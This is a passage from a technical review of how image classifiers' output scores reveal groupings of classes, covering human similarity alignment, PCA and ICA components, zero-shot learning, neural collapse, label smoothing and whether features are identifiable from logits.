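WordNet records how lexicographers sorted concepts, which may differ from how people judge similarity. The odd-one-out task measures those judgments more directly. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. To run the same task on a network, one computes the similarity of each pair of pictures from the network's features or logits and picks the picture outside the most similar pair. Random guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time.

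In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) ran many networks on pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, for which 5,301 people had given 1.46 million answers. Because people disagree, even a perfect model could match only about 67% of the answers. A network's ImageNet accuracy was almost unrelated to its agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10). The training task and data mattered much more. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on larger and more varied sets of classes, agreed with people more than those trained on ImageNet alone.

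They found that in networks trained with ordinary softmax, the logits matched human judgments better than the penultimate features did, which supports Lu's method of looking for groups in the class scores. The networks captured distinctions involving food and animals well but did badly on objects related to sport or royalty. Soccer balls and helmets, or cats, may therefore be a poor basis for judging the groups as a whole.

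The researchers also found that a linear transformation of the features, fitted to one set of human judgments, greatly improved agreement with two other sets. Much of the information people use in these judgments is therefore present in the features but weighted wrongly. PCA orders components by variance, so it would rank an underweighted property low.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested broad and narrow distinctions separately. When a triplet contained two pictures of one class and a third from another, classifiers and networks trained to match pictures with captions agreed with people in 82% to 94% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another (89%). When all three pictures came from widely different categories, a vision transformer trained as a classifier agreed with people in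 only 36% of cases, barely better than guessing, while people agreed with one another in 62%. For triplets from within one category, it agreed with people in only 46%. This network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After further training on simulated human judgments, it placed lizards closer to the other animals.

This seems to conflict with the weights that Filus and Żarski examined, in which animals and artefacts formed two broad blocks of similar classes. But those blocks describe whole classes, whereas each triplet depends on three individual pictures. The resemblance among animals can be clear across whole classes but too weak to decide a single comparison between a lizard, a dog and a fern.

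The closest human counterpart to Lu's components comes from Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They took 4.7 million existing odd-one-out answers from people and computed 20 million more from VGG-16's penultimate features. They looked for a small number of sparse, non-negative dimensions that could predict each set of answers, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Two raters who did not know each dimension's source judged it as mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food"), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people, while visual and mixed ones had a much larger share in the network.

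The overall patterns of similarity still had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matching pair of dimensions reached 0.80. But even good matches had differences. The network's "animal" dimension was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Someone choosing a label from the top pictures would have missed this, and Lu's "dog-ness" may have the same problem. However, VGG-16's dimensions came from features and odd-one-out answers, so the result doesn't apply directly to components of class scores.

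The visual bias was smaller in CLIP, a network that learns by matching pictures with their captions, but still present. More recent work shows that networks can learn relations of meaning that don't depend on looks, even without captions. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, wrote words on photographs and measured how networks responded to them. "Germany" and "Berlin" look nothing alike in print, but one of the largest DINOv3 models, which train on pictures without labels or captions, placed the capital among the ten words nearest to the country, out of 1,560, for 60% of the countries tested. CLIP reached 55%, and the older DINOv2 models at most 2%. These models are not classifiers, though, and the result doesn't show that Lu's GoogLeNet had learned anything similar.

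### Recognising classes without training pictures

Lu's only quantitative test of the components started from the gap between what classes look like and what kind of thing they are. The task was zero-shot learning, which means recognising classes for which the network had no training pictures. GoogLeNet was trained on 1,000 classes, and the test pictures came from 20,842 others. WordNet contains both sets, so it can connect them if one can translate components into positions in WordNet.

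Lu first turned WordNet into coordinates. Multidimensional scaling, a method that places points so as to reproduce a given table of distances, gave each of the 21,842 known and unknown classes a position with 21,632 coordinates. Each known class also had a list of loadings on the k components, which Lu rescaled so that their absolute values summed to one. (Strictly, the method calls for the components' values at the network's average output for each class. Lu approximated this output by 1 for the class itself and 0 for all others, which leaves just the loadings.)

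Lu then linked component space to WordNet space with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a direction in each space such that the known classes' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Both pictures and class names can be projected into the resulting shared space. For a new picture, Lu computed the softmax outputs and their component values, rescaled and projected these values, and chose the classes whose WordNet positions were nearest by cosine.

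A picture of a donkey, for instance, might produce fairly high scores for zebra and sorrel, a kind of horse. If "donkey" were one of the unknown classes, it would be close to both in WordNet, so it could rank near the top.

| Components | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, random | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 100, PCA | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| 100, ICA | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| 500, random | 1.8% | 8.8% |
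| 500, PCA | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| 500, ICA | 1.8% | 9.7% |

A random guess among 20,842 classes would be right 0.005% of the time, so 1.6% is over 300 times better than chance. It also beat the two leading methods of the time, DeViSE (0.8%) and ConSE (1.4%), which used word statistics from Wikipedia instead of WordNet. Lu's GoogLeNet was more accurate on the known classes than the network behind those results (67.1% against 55.6%). That could have helped, but Lu got essentially the same zero-shot accuracy with AlexNet. Today one would instead use a model such as CLIP, which maps pictures and text into the same space, so it can compare a new picture directly with the names of the candidate classes.

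PCA and ICA were almost bound to tie, as noted earlier, because their components differ only by a reversible linear change, which CCA ignores. If p is a picture's list of values on the k principal components, its list of values on the ICA components is

s = Rp, with R = VD^(−½)

where D^(−½) is the whitening step and V the rotation. CCA forms weighted sums of the component values, and for any list of weights a,

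aᵀs = aᵀRp = (Rᵀa)ᵀp

Every weighted sum of ICA components is therefore also a weighted sum of principal components, with different weights but the same value for every picture.

Only the rescaling step breaks this equivalence, because a sum of absolute values depends on the axes. The point (1, 0) has a sum of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. Rescaling changes only the length of a picture's list, and the final cosine does not depend on length, so rescaling affects the result only because Lu subtracts an average between the two steps. The effect is small, and the published accuracies of PCA and ICA on the unknown classes differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

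The experiment therefore measures the subspace that the components span, not how easy its axes are to interpret. The axes would matter if each unknown class could depend on only three or four components, as in the lasso of Feng and colleagues. ICA's components should then do better than PCA's if they match groups of classes.

Random components span a different subspace, so comparing PCA with them is informative. With 100 dimensions, top-20 accuracy was 8.6% for PCA and 5.2% for random components, which shows that PCA's leading components keep more of what distinguishes the unknown classes. Most of this advantage disappeared with 500 dimensions, and only 0.1 percentage points remained with 900, since any 900 dimensions cover nearly all of the 1,000.

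Random components also did surprisingly well on the first guess, at 1.4%. They contain no groups, so most of that success must come from GoogLeNet's outputs and from WordNet. CCA had over 21,000 WordNet coordinates for only 1,000 known classes, so unless it is constrained, it can match almost any set of components perfectly, even meaningless ones.

WordNet also explains much of why the wrong guesses seem sensible. For one test picture, Lu's method proposed ratite (the group of flightless birds that includes the ostrich), kiwi, moa, elephant bird and emu. These classes have nearly the same position in WordNet, so a picture placed near one of them is near them all. The list is therefore weak evidence that the components capture a concept of flightless birds.

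## Why a network trained on unrelated labels groups them, and when the groups vanish

A classifier that fitted its training pictures perfectly and returned their one-hot labels would give PCA no groups to find, as the earlier calculation for 1,000 classes showed. With K classes and equally many pictures of each, the covariance matrix of its outputs would be

C = (1/K)(I − J/K)

where I is the identity matrix and J a K × K matrix of ones. Multiplying J by loadings that sum to zero gives zero, so C rescales every such list by the same factor, 1/K, and has K − 1 equal eigenvalues. Any group that PCA finds reliably must come from a departure from this null case.

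### Groups that come from class sizes

Unequal class sizes can create groups that have nothing to do with what the pictures show. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) considers one-hot labels where half of the classes have R times as many examples as the other half. The singular values of the label table measure how strongly each pattern is present in it. (In PCA, an eigenvalue is the square of a singular value of the centred table, divided by the number of rows.) Distinctions among the large classes have a singular value of √R, the contrast between large and small classes has √((R + 1)/2), and distinctions among the small classes have 1. The table therefore contains a group of large classes and a group of small ones, although no two classes have labels more alike than any other two.

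A real network learned the distinctions in the same order. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 pictures each and two with 10 each. The network first separated the two large classes from each other, then began to recognise the small ones, and finally told the two small classes apart.

The classes of ILSVRC2012 also differ in size, though most have close to the maximum number of pictures. If the outputs matched the labels perfectly, the leading components would consist mainly of arbitrary mixtures of the largest classes. Using the same number of pictures from every class would remove this effect.

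### Groups that come from shared features

The more interesting departures arise because a network computes all its scores from the same features. For a picture with penultimate features h, one training step changes class i's row of the last layer by η(tᵢ − pᵢ)h, where η is the learning rate, tᵢ the label (1 or 0) and pᵢ the predicted probability. If the last layer starts at zero, every probability is 1/K. Averaging the first step over a balanced set of pictures then gives

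wᵢ = (η/K)(μᵢ − μ)

where μᵢ is the average feature vector of class i and μ the average over all pictures. The labels determine only which pictures enter each average. If huskies and Eskimo dogs both produce high values for features that respond to fur and pointed ears, their averages are similar, and so are their rows. From then on, any furry picture raises both logits.

Later steps push similar classes apart. If the network gives Eskimo dog a probability of 0.4 for a picture of a husky, the step moves the Eskimo dog row away from that picture's features. The school bus row hardly moves because its probability is near zero. But the push is proportional to the wrong probability, so it weakens as that probability falls. At 0.001 it is 400 times weaker than at 0.4, and much of the shared movement may remain.

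*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) separates the effect of the pictures from that of the labels. The experiment split each of CIFAR-10's ten classes in two at random and trained a network to tell the 20 resulting classes apart. The two halves of "cat", for example, had different labels but the same kind of pictures. Early in training, the penultimate-layer features moved towards 10 clusters instead of 20. By the end, training on the labels had separated the halves, but each half was still closer to the other half of its original class than to other classes. Husky and Eskimo dog are a milder case, with different labels but similar pictures.

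### Why broad groups tend to come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain why a network might learn "dog" before it learns the breeds. They solved the equations of training for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions, which learns to output the properties of an item, such as that a canary can fly. The table of items and properties splits into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items (animals against plants) with a pattern over the properties (moving against having roots), and has a singular value s. During training, the strength a of the mode in the network follows

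a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is its strength at the start and τ depends on the learning rate. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. Learning a mode takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), so a mode with twice the singular value takes roughly half as long.

In the familiar four-class example, suppose dog and cat share one property, car and bus share another, and each class also has one of its own. "Animals against vehicles" then has a singular value of √3, and "dog against cat" has 1. If both start at a strength of 0.001, "dog against cat" has reached only 7% of its final strength when "animals against vehicles" is half learned. By the time "dog against cat" is half learned, "animals against vehicles" is 99% learned. If training stopped between these two points, the network would show two clear groups.

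This order depends on the network's depth. Saxe and colleagues found that a network with a single layer of weights learns all modes in about the same time. The broadest distinctions are not always learned first. If birds and fish differ enough, the distinction between them can have a larger singular value than the one between animals and plants.

The same theory gives a threshold for learning a group hidden in noise. Suppose that K₁ of N₁ items share K₂ of N₂ properties. If SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which grows with the gap between how often the properties occur inside and outside the group, the network learns the group only if

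SNR · K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂) > 1

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a group of 120 items needs 11 shared properties to be learned, while a pair needs 633. If image classes behave similarly, a group of ImageNet's many dog breeds is far easier to learn than a group of two or three related classes.

Besides linearity, the proofs assume squared error instead of cross-entropy, a very small learning rate, small random starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. The proofs also use a table of properties as targets. Dog and cat have similar entries in that table, so the targets already contain the groups. A classifier's one-hot labels contain no groups, and its nearest equivalent of the property table is the average input for each class, so the hierarchy would have to come from the pictures.

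Some evidence still suggests that classifiers follow a similar order. Filus and Żarski observed that agreement with WordNet rose early and later fell slightly, as one would expect if broad groups form first and finer distinctions then weaken them.

### Groups without readable axes

Zhao and Thrampoulidis extended this account to language models that predict the next word. A word corresponds to a class, and the text before it corresponds to a picture. The same text can have several possible next words, so the targets do contain resemblances. For example, "dog" and "wolf" can both complete "The organism that hunts in groups is". They built a table with a 1 wherever a word follows a given text in the training data and a 0 elsewhere, then centred it. Their theory implies that training arranges the vectors for words and texts according to the singular directions of this table, although the network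 never computes the table.

With simple sentences about organisms, the first direction separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. A small transformer learned the broad categories by epoch 20 and finer ones, such as "lives in water", between epochs 40 and 200.

Results on real text were less tidy. Using 1,000 words and 10,000 short passages from children's stories or Wikipedia, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single directions often had no readable meaning. They then grouped words that had the same pattern of positive and negative values on the first five to seven directions. Some of these groups consisted of past-tense verbs, proper names, months or numbers, but others had no clear theme.

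An incoherent list of top classes for one principal component is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no groups. The groups may occupy regions defined by several components together, like the slanted lines in Lu's PCA plots. An analyst can look for them using sign patterns, without ICA's rotation. But five components produce 32 lists and seven produce 128, so this method needs the same controls for chance as lists of top classes.

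The theory does not fully explain Lu's groups. It assumes that training can give each text any feature vector, that there are at least as many features as words, and that training continues indefinitely. The result about learning order also assumes squared error. Letting the feature vectors take any value removes the inputs from the problem, so only the labels can create structure. Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that the theory then predicts no groups for balanced one-hot labels. Lu's groups must largely come from a constraint that this assumption leaves out, which is that a real network processes every picture with the same weights and so cannot easily give two similar pictures unrelated features.

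### Neural collapse

With enough training, a network can come close to doing so anyway. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies practically all its training pictures correctly. They described four changes in the last layer, which together make up neural collapse:

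1. The penultimate features of all pictures in a class shrink towards the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. The cosine between any two approaches −1/(K − 1), which is the widest equal spacing possible.
3. The rows of W become proportional to these centred class averages.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose average is nearest to the picture's features.

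The first three changes determine the covariance of the logits. Let M be the matrix whose columns are the centred class averages, each of length r. Equal lengths and equal angles mean that

MᵀM = r² · K/(K − 1) · (I − J/K)

By the third change, W = αMᵀ for some constant α. By the first, every picture of class c has the features of its class average, so its centred logits are column c of αMᵀM. The correct class gets αr², and every wrong class gets −αr²/(K − 1). Averaging over a balanced set of pictures gives

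Cov(y) = α²r⁴ · K/(K − 1)² · (I − J/K)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the covariance matrix of the one-hot labels. The logits again have K − 1 equal eigenvalues. Switching from softmax outputs to logits cannot recover the groups after complete collapse, because all wrong classes have exactly the same logit.

K classes can all be equally far apart only if the network has at least K − 1 features. GoogLeNet has enough for 1,000 classes, but ResNet-18 does not.

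### How far real networks get

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, including ImageNet. Their ImageNet runs made perfect fitting unusually easy, because they used only 600 pictures per class, lasted 300 epochs, and left out the random crops and flips that normally make pictures harder to memorise. They counted the final phase as starting at a training accuracy of 99.6%. The measures of collapse moved in the predicted direction for VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201, but this doesn't show that the networks reached the limit.

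Training into this phase did not reliably improve accuracy on ImageNet either. Between the first epoch with practically no training errors and the last epoch, test accuracy rose from 47.3% to 50.1% for VGG-19, but fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet-152 and from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet-201. Someone training for accuracy may well stop earlier, so many networks in use are probably some way from collapse. In a smaller experiment, *The Sign Code* (2026) reports that simple networks trained for 80 epochs on photographs of house numbers mostly still had more scatter within classes than between them.

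The training algorithm also affects whether a network moves towards collapse. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out about 3,900 training runs on three small datasets. They compared SGD, which is plain gradient descent on small batches, with Adam and AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before this adjustment, while AdamW applies it to the weights separately. Networks trained with SGD and Adam moved towards collapse, but those trained with AdamW did not. In one comparison on small pictures of clothing, a measure of how far the class averages are from equal spacing fell from about 0.8 to 0.29 with SGD and Adam, but only to 0.54 with AdamW.

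Zhao and colleagues also proved that the column sums of W do not shrink to zero under a simplified version of AdamW, whereas full collapse would require them to. These sums only shift all of a picture's logits by the same amount, so the uneven spacing is more relevant to class groups. Uneven spacing allows groups to form, although the classes that are closer together need not resemble each other.

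### Why a nearly flat spectrum can still show groups

PCA's first component is the direction with the largest eigenvalue, however small the difference. For example, four classes whose logits have collapsed almost completely might have the covariance matrix I − J/4, plus a slight resemblance that adds 0.01 to the covariance of dog with cat and of car with bus. "Animals against vehicles" then has an eigenvalue of 1.01, while "dog against cat" and "car against bus" both have 0.99, so PCA returns the correct contrast first. With exact arithmetic, it would do so even if the resemblance were a million times smaller.

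In practice, other small irregularities can obscure the resemblance. Suppose the variance of the dog score is also 0.05 higher, perhaps because the dataset has more pictures of dogs. The first component then has loadings of about 0.83 for dog, −0.06 for cat and −0.39 for both vehicles, so it no longer shows the animal group. Groups therefore vanish from the leading components when the effect of resemblance becomes weaker than the effects of unequal class sizes, noise and other accidents, which can happen long before collapse is complete.

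The traces that survive can be enough to recover the original classes. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs of mostly unrelated things, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its features had collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures. Within each cluster, they reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together, and split the points into two groups without using the original labels. A linear classifier trained on these groups identified the ten original classes in new pictures with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

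The structure within the clusters was still visible after 1,000 epochs. It appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. It was also weaker for similar classes. When the researchers used CIFAR-100's official broad categories as labels, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but were separate from buses and trains, and crabs were mixed with lobsters. The original classes were much easier to separate when the researchers merged classes at random.

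These traces are in the penultimate features. The five-label network has only five logits, so it cannot output a separate score for each of the ten classes, and an analysis of outputs like Lu's might miss a distinction that the features still contain.

### Label smoothing

Some training methods remove resemblances between classes from the outputs, on purpose or as a side effect. Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with targets of (1 − α) + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each wrong one, where K is the number of classes. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, these targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by the same amount, ln 9001, or about 9.1.

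Label smoothing makes the loss depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes, which one-hot labels leave open. Suppose again that a four-class network gives 0.9 to dog for a picture of a dog. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.353 if the other three classes share the remaining 0.1 equally, but 0.501 if cat gets 0.098 and car and bus get 0.001 each. Training therefore penalises the network for giving cat a higher probability than car, even though a dog looks more like a cat.

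Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) showed this effect in networks trained on ImageNet in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*. They projected the features of toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a fish) onto a plane. Without smoothing, the two kinds of poodle lay close together, and individual poodle pictures differed in their distance from the tench. With smoothing, the poodles formed an arc at a nearly constant distance from the tench, so the features no longer showed how tench-like each poodle was. Accuracy was 80.9% with and without smoothing, so this loss of information could not be detected from accuracy alone.

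Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which of 600 training pictures the network received. Late in training, the estimate fell almost to the level at which the logits reveal only the picture's class, and smoothing made it fall further. Smoothing also made distillation less effective. On handwritten digits, it lowered a large network's error rate from 0.67% to 0.59%, but raised the error rate of a small network that learned from the large one from 0.74% to 0.91%.

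Some groups can survive smoothing. The two kinds of poodle were still hard to separate, even on the training pictures. On a dataset of ten kinds of clothing, however, Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025), in *Label Smoothing++*, found that smoothing placed the class centres at equal distances from one another. Plausibly, classes stay close when the network has trouble telling them apart, while weaker resemblances between easily separated classes disappear.

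Chhabra and colleagues propose a variant of label smoothing that is meant to keep the groups. It still gives 1 − α to the correct class, but learns how to divide α among the wrong ones. The division starts out equal for each class, and training moves it towards the network's own predictions. On CIFAR-10, the learned labels for dog gave a large share to cat. The distances between the clothing classes remained similar to those with one-hot labels, and the variant was more accurate than ordinary smoothing in nearly all the tests. But because the learned shares follow the network's predictions, they can also reinforce an accidental resemblance. They are also the same for every picture of a class, so they don't train the network to represent that one poodle looks more like a sheep than another does.

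Label smoothing came later than GoogLeNet, so it cannot have affected Lu's results. Anyone repeating the analysis on a newer classifier should check how it was trained before comparing the groups.

### Class averages and single pictures

Resemblance between whole classes and resemblance in single pictures can contribute to the components in opposite ways. Adelöw and colleagues separate them by writing a network's output for a picture x of class j as

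f(x) = μⱼ + δ(x)

Here μⱼ is the average output for the class (earlier it was the average features), and δ(x) is the deviation of the picture's output from that average. The covariance matrix likewise splits into the covariance of the class averages plus the average covariance within classes.

Suppose that two terriers are among 1,000 equally common classes, and that on average the network gives 0.7 to the correct terrier and 0.3 to the other. Pictures of all other classes get zero for both. The same averages can arise in three ways:

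| Outputs for the correct and the other terrier | Covariance from averages | Covariance from deviations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.00042 | 0 | 0.00042 |
| Half the pictures 1 and 0, half 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.00042 | −0.00018 | 0.00024 |
| 70% of pictures 1 and 0, 30% 0 and 1 | 0.00042 | −0.00042 | about 0 |

In the last row, the network mistakes one terrier for the other in 30% of the pictures, but is always completely confident. The probabilities for the two are never high together, so PCA on the individual pictures finds no positive covariance and no terrier group. PCA on the 1,000 class averages would find the group. Computing the averages requires labels, which Lu's method doesn't need, but they are a useful check when softmax outputs are close to 0 or 1. With logits, the deviations can instead strengthen a group, because an especially furry picture may raise the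 scores of all dogs.

One-hot training tends to shrink the deviations. Adelöw and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 in which a network learns partly from its own predictions. The methods that kept using the one-hot labels lost much of the variation between pictures of the same class, though to different degrees. The researchers' own method, which uses the labels only at the start and then trains on a running average of earlier predictions, preserved more of it. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100.

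### When a group is missing

If dogs do not form a group in a classifier's outputs, their scores did not vary together strongly enough, on those pictures and in that form of output, to stand out from other influences on the components. The network may still treat a husky and a poodle as related. Its features may contain what the two share, as in the experiment with five merged labels, or confident mistakes may have cancelled the covariance.

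Repeating the analysis on versions of the network saved during training would help identify why a group is missing. If a dog group is clear after 25 epochs and gone after 300, later training weakened it, and the network must once have used features that dogs share. If the group never appears, even in the class averages and with equally many pictures per class, shared dog features probably have little influence on the scores. Testing pictures from outside the training set would also help, because a network fits them less closely. A group might reappear there, but Yang and colleagues cite conflicting findings on whether collapse extends to such pictures.

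## What the outputs reveal and hide about the layers beneath

Lu reads the components as visual features that similar classes share, which is a claim about the inside of the network, although the components come only from its outputs. Logits do give some access to the penultimate features, because y = Wh + b. If e is a component's list of loadings, computed on logits, its value for a picture is

e·(y − ȳ) = (Wᵀe)·(h − h̄)

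Each component of the logits therefore measures one direction in the feature space, Wᵀe. But this is true of any list of loadings, even a random one, so it doesn't show that the direction has a special role in the network. The relationship doesn't hold for softmax outputs, which Lu used to find the "dog-ness" component, because probabilities are not weighted sums of the features.

### Two networks with identical outputs

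Two small networks, each with two features and three classes, can illustrate what can't be determined from a classifier's outputs. In network A, one feature measures fur and the other measures wheels. In network B, each feature measures a mixture of fur and wheels.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | fur | 2 × fur + wheels |
| Second feature | wheels | fur + 2 × wheels |
| Weights for dog | (3, 0) | (2, −1) |
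| Weights for car | (0, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| Weights for strawberry | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Features of a picture with fur 3 and wheels 1 | (3, 1) | (7, 5) |
| Logits for dog, car and strawberry | 9, 3, 0 | 9, 3, 0 |

A and B produce the same logits for every picture, so nobody can tell from the outputs which network produced them, and PCA and ICA return the same components for both. If ICA finds a component that measures fur, that component matches a single feature in A but a combination of two in B.

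There is a limit to how much such networks can differ. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* gives a theorem about two networks that have the same number of features, m, and assign the same probabilities to every picture. If one of them meets a condition called diversity, then

h = Qh′

where h and h′ are the two networks' features for the same picture, and Q is an invertible matrix that is the same for all pictures. This result is known as linear identifiability. In the example, Q has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

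Diversity requires the pictures' feature vectors to span all m dimensions, so that every direction has a nonzero component in at least one picture. It also requires the differences between the classes' weight vectors to span all m dimensions, so that moving the features in any direction changes the probability of some class relative to another.

The proof is short. For any class i and a fixed reference class 0, the softmax formula without biases gives

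ln(pᵢ/p₀) = (wᵢ − w₀)·h

If the probabilities are equal, the right-hand side must have the same value in both networks. Diversity guarantees m independent differences wᵢ − w₀. Stacking them as the rows of a square matrix L, and the corresponding differences from the other network as L′, gives Lh = L′h′. L is invertible, so h = L⁻¹L′h′. (A network with biases fits the theorem if one adds a feature that always equals 1. The two networks' features may then also differ by a constant shift.)

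When an invertible linear map relates the features of two networks, if a weighted sum of the features separates dogs from cats in one network, another weighted sum does so in the other. But the map can change the individual features, their variances and the angles between feature vectors. The outputs can thus determine the feature space without determining its axes, so a component that people can easily interpret need not be an axis that the network uses.

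The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers. Two networks with different architectures can produce the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) write in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that extending such results to earlier layers would first require identifiability theorems for those layers, which is an open problem.

### Which networks meet the condition

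With K classes, at most K − 1 of the weight differences are independent. A network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes can therefore meet the condition only if it has at most 999 features.

| Network | Features | Can it meet the condition? | Independent feature directions that change no logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | yes | possibly none |
| GoogLeNet | 1,024 | no | at least 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | no | at least 1,048 |
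| AlexNet | 4,096 | no | at least 3,096 |

Whether ResNet-18 meets the condition depends on its trained weights and the pictures, and one can check by computing the ranks of the two sets of vectors. GoogLeNet, the network used for Lu's published results, narrowly fails to meet the condition.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) showed in *All or None* that, even without diversity, the features of two models with equal outputs match up to an invertible linear map once they are projected onto the subspace that affects the probabilities. This holds even if the models have different numbers of features. Outside that subspace, one model's features can be an arbitrary, even nonlinear, distortion of the other's. Their theorem is about language models that predict the next word, but they note that the analysis also applies to other models that assign probabilities to labels.

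For GoogLeNet, the probabilities can therefore determine at most 999 of the 1,024 feature dimensions. The number of components an analyst keeps can matter much more, because 200 components of the logits measure only 200 of those dimensions.

### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent features. Whether they do depends on how one measures the difference between outputs.

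*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proposes a logit distance d. To compute it, one subtracts each picture's mean logit, takes the squared distance between the two networks' lists of logits, and averages over the pictures to get d². The similarity of the features then satisfies

m_CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(mμₘ)

Here m_CCA is the mean of the correlations that canonical correlation analysis finds between the two sets of features. It equals 1 if one set is an invertible linear transformation of the other. The number μₘ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of one network's logit covariance matrix, which is the variance of the logits' m-th principal component.

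Suppose two networks each have 512 features and 1,000 logits, and their corresponding logits typically differ by 0.1. Then d² is about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the 512th eigenvalue is 0.1, the bound guarantees a similarity of at least 1 − 10/51.2, or 0.80. If the eigenvalue is 0.01, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. When a feature direction hardly affects the logits, two networks can differ greatly along it and still have similar logits. In networks with more features than classes, such as GoogLeNet, the m-th eigenvalue (where m is the number of features) does not exist, so the bound doesn't apply.

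A more common measure of the difference between outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where p and q are the two networks' probabilities. Each class counts in proportion to its probability, so unlikely classes hardly matter. Suppose that for a picture of a dog, one network gives 0.999 to dog, 0.000999 to cat and 0.000001 to car, and another network swaps the values for cat and car. The KL divergence is only 0.007, but the squared logit distance is 95. One network ranks cat far above car and the other does the opposite, which is the kind of difference that decides whether dogs and cats form a group in the logits.

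If no probability is below some value τ, the KL divergence does limit the logit distance:

d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) · KL

But for the dog picture, where τ is one in a million, this upper limit is about 5 million, while the true value is 95. So the limit is useless unless the KL divergence is extremely small.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their features. They constructed pairs of models in which the classes occupy different positions in the feature space, then lengthened the weight vectors without changing the features. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

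They saw a similar rearrangement in real training when they trained a ResNet-18, reduced to two features in its penultimate layer, several times on CIFAR-10. Trucks were always next to automobiles, but their neighbor on the other side was ships in one run and horses in another. Those two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their features had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

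This experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. The KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not nearly equal. With only two features, ten clusters are crowded together, so which ones are neighbours may depend more on chance than in a network with hundreds of features. The experiment still shows that networks with almost the same test loss can place the same class beside different neighbours. Repeating an analysis like Lu's on several training runs would show which groups recur.

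Distillation can also test whether networks with similar outputs have similar features. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* used artificial pictures of birds in 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. A teacher network learned both the classes and the attributes. Student networks with the same architecture learned only from the teacher's class scores, either by reducing the KL divergence or by matching the logits. The paper then measured how well a linear classifier could recover the attributes from each network's features.

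| | Classes correct | Attributes correct | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would succeed 3% of the time, so the KL-trained student had lost nearly all of this information, although it recognised the classes slightly better than its teacher. Part of the gap between the two students may come from logits being easier to train on, because the student trained on them ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence. Still, the result shows that class accuracy is a poor guide to what else the features contain. It also suggests that the teacher's logits contained information about the attributes, since a student could learn most of the attributes from them.

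### Feature directions that change no logit

Some information in the features never reaches the logits. Changing the features along a direction v leaves every logit unchanged if Wv = 0, which means that v is in the null space of W. For example, if two features had equal weights in each class's logit, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would not change any logit. If ResNet-50 represented whether an animal is tame only along such directions, no analysis of its logits could find a group of pets.

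Null-space content has no effect on the network's answers, so one can explain them without it. But it matters for understanding what the network represents and for training a new last layer to recognise other classes.

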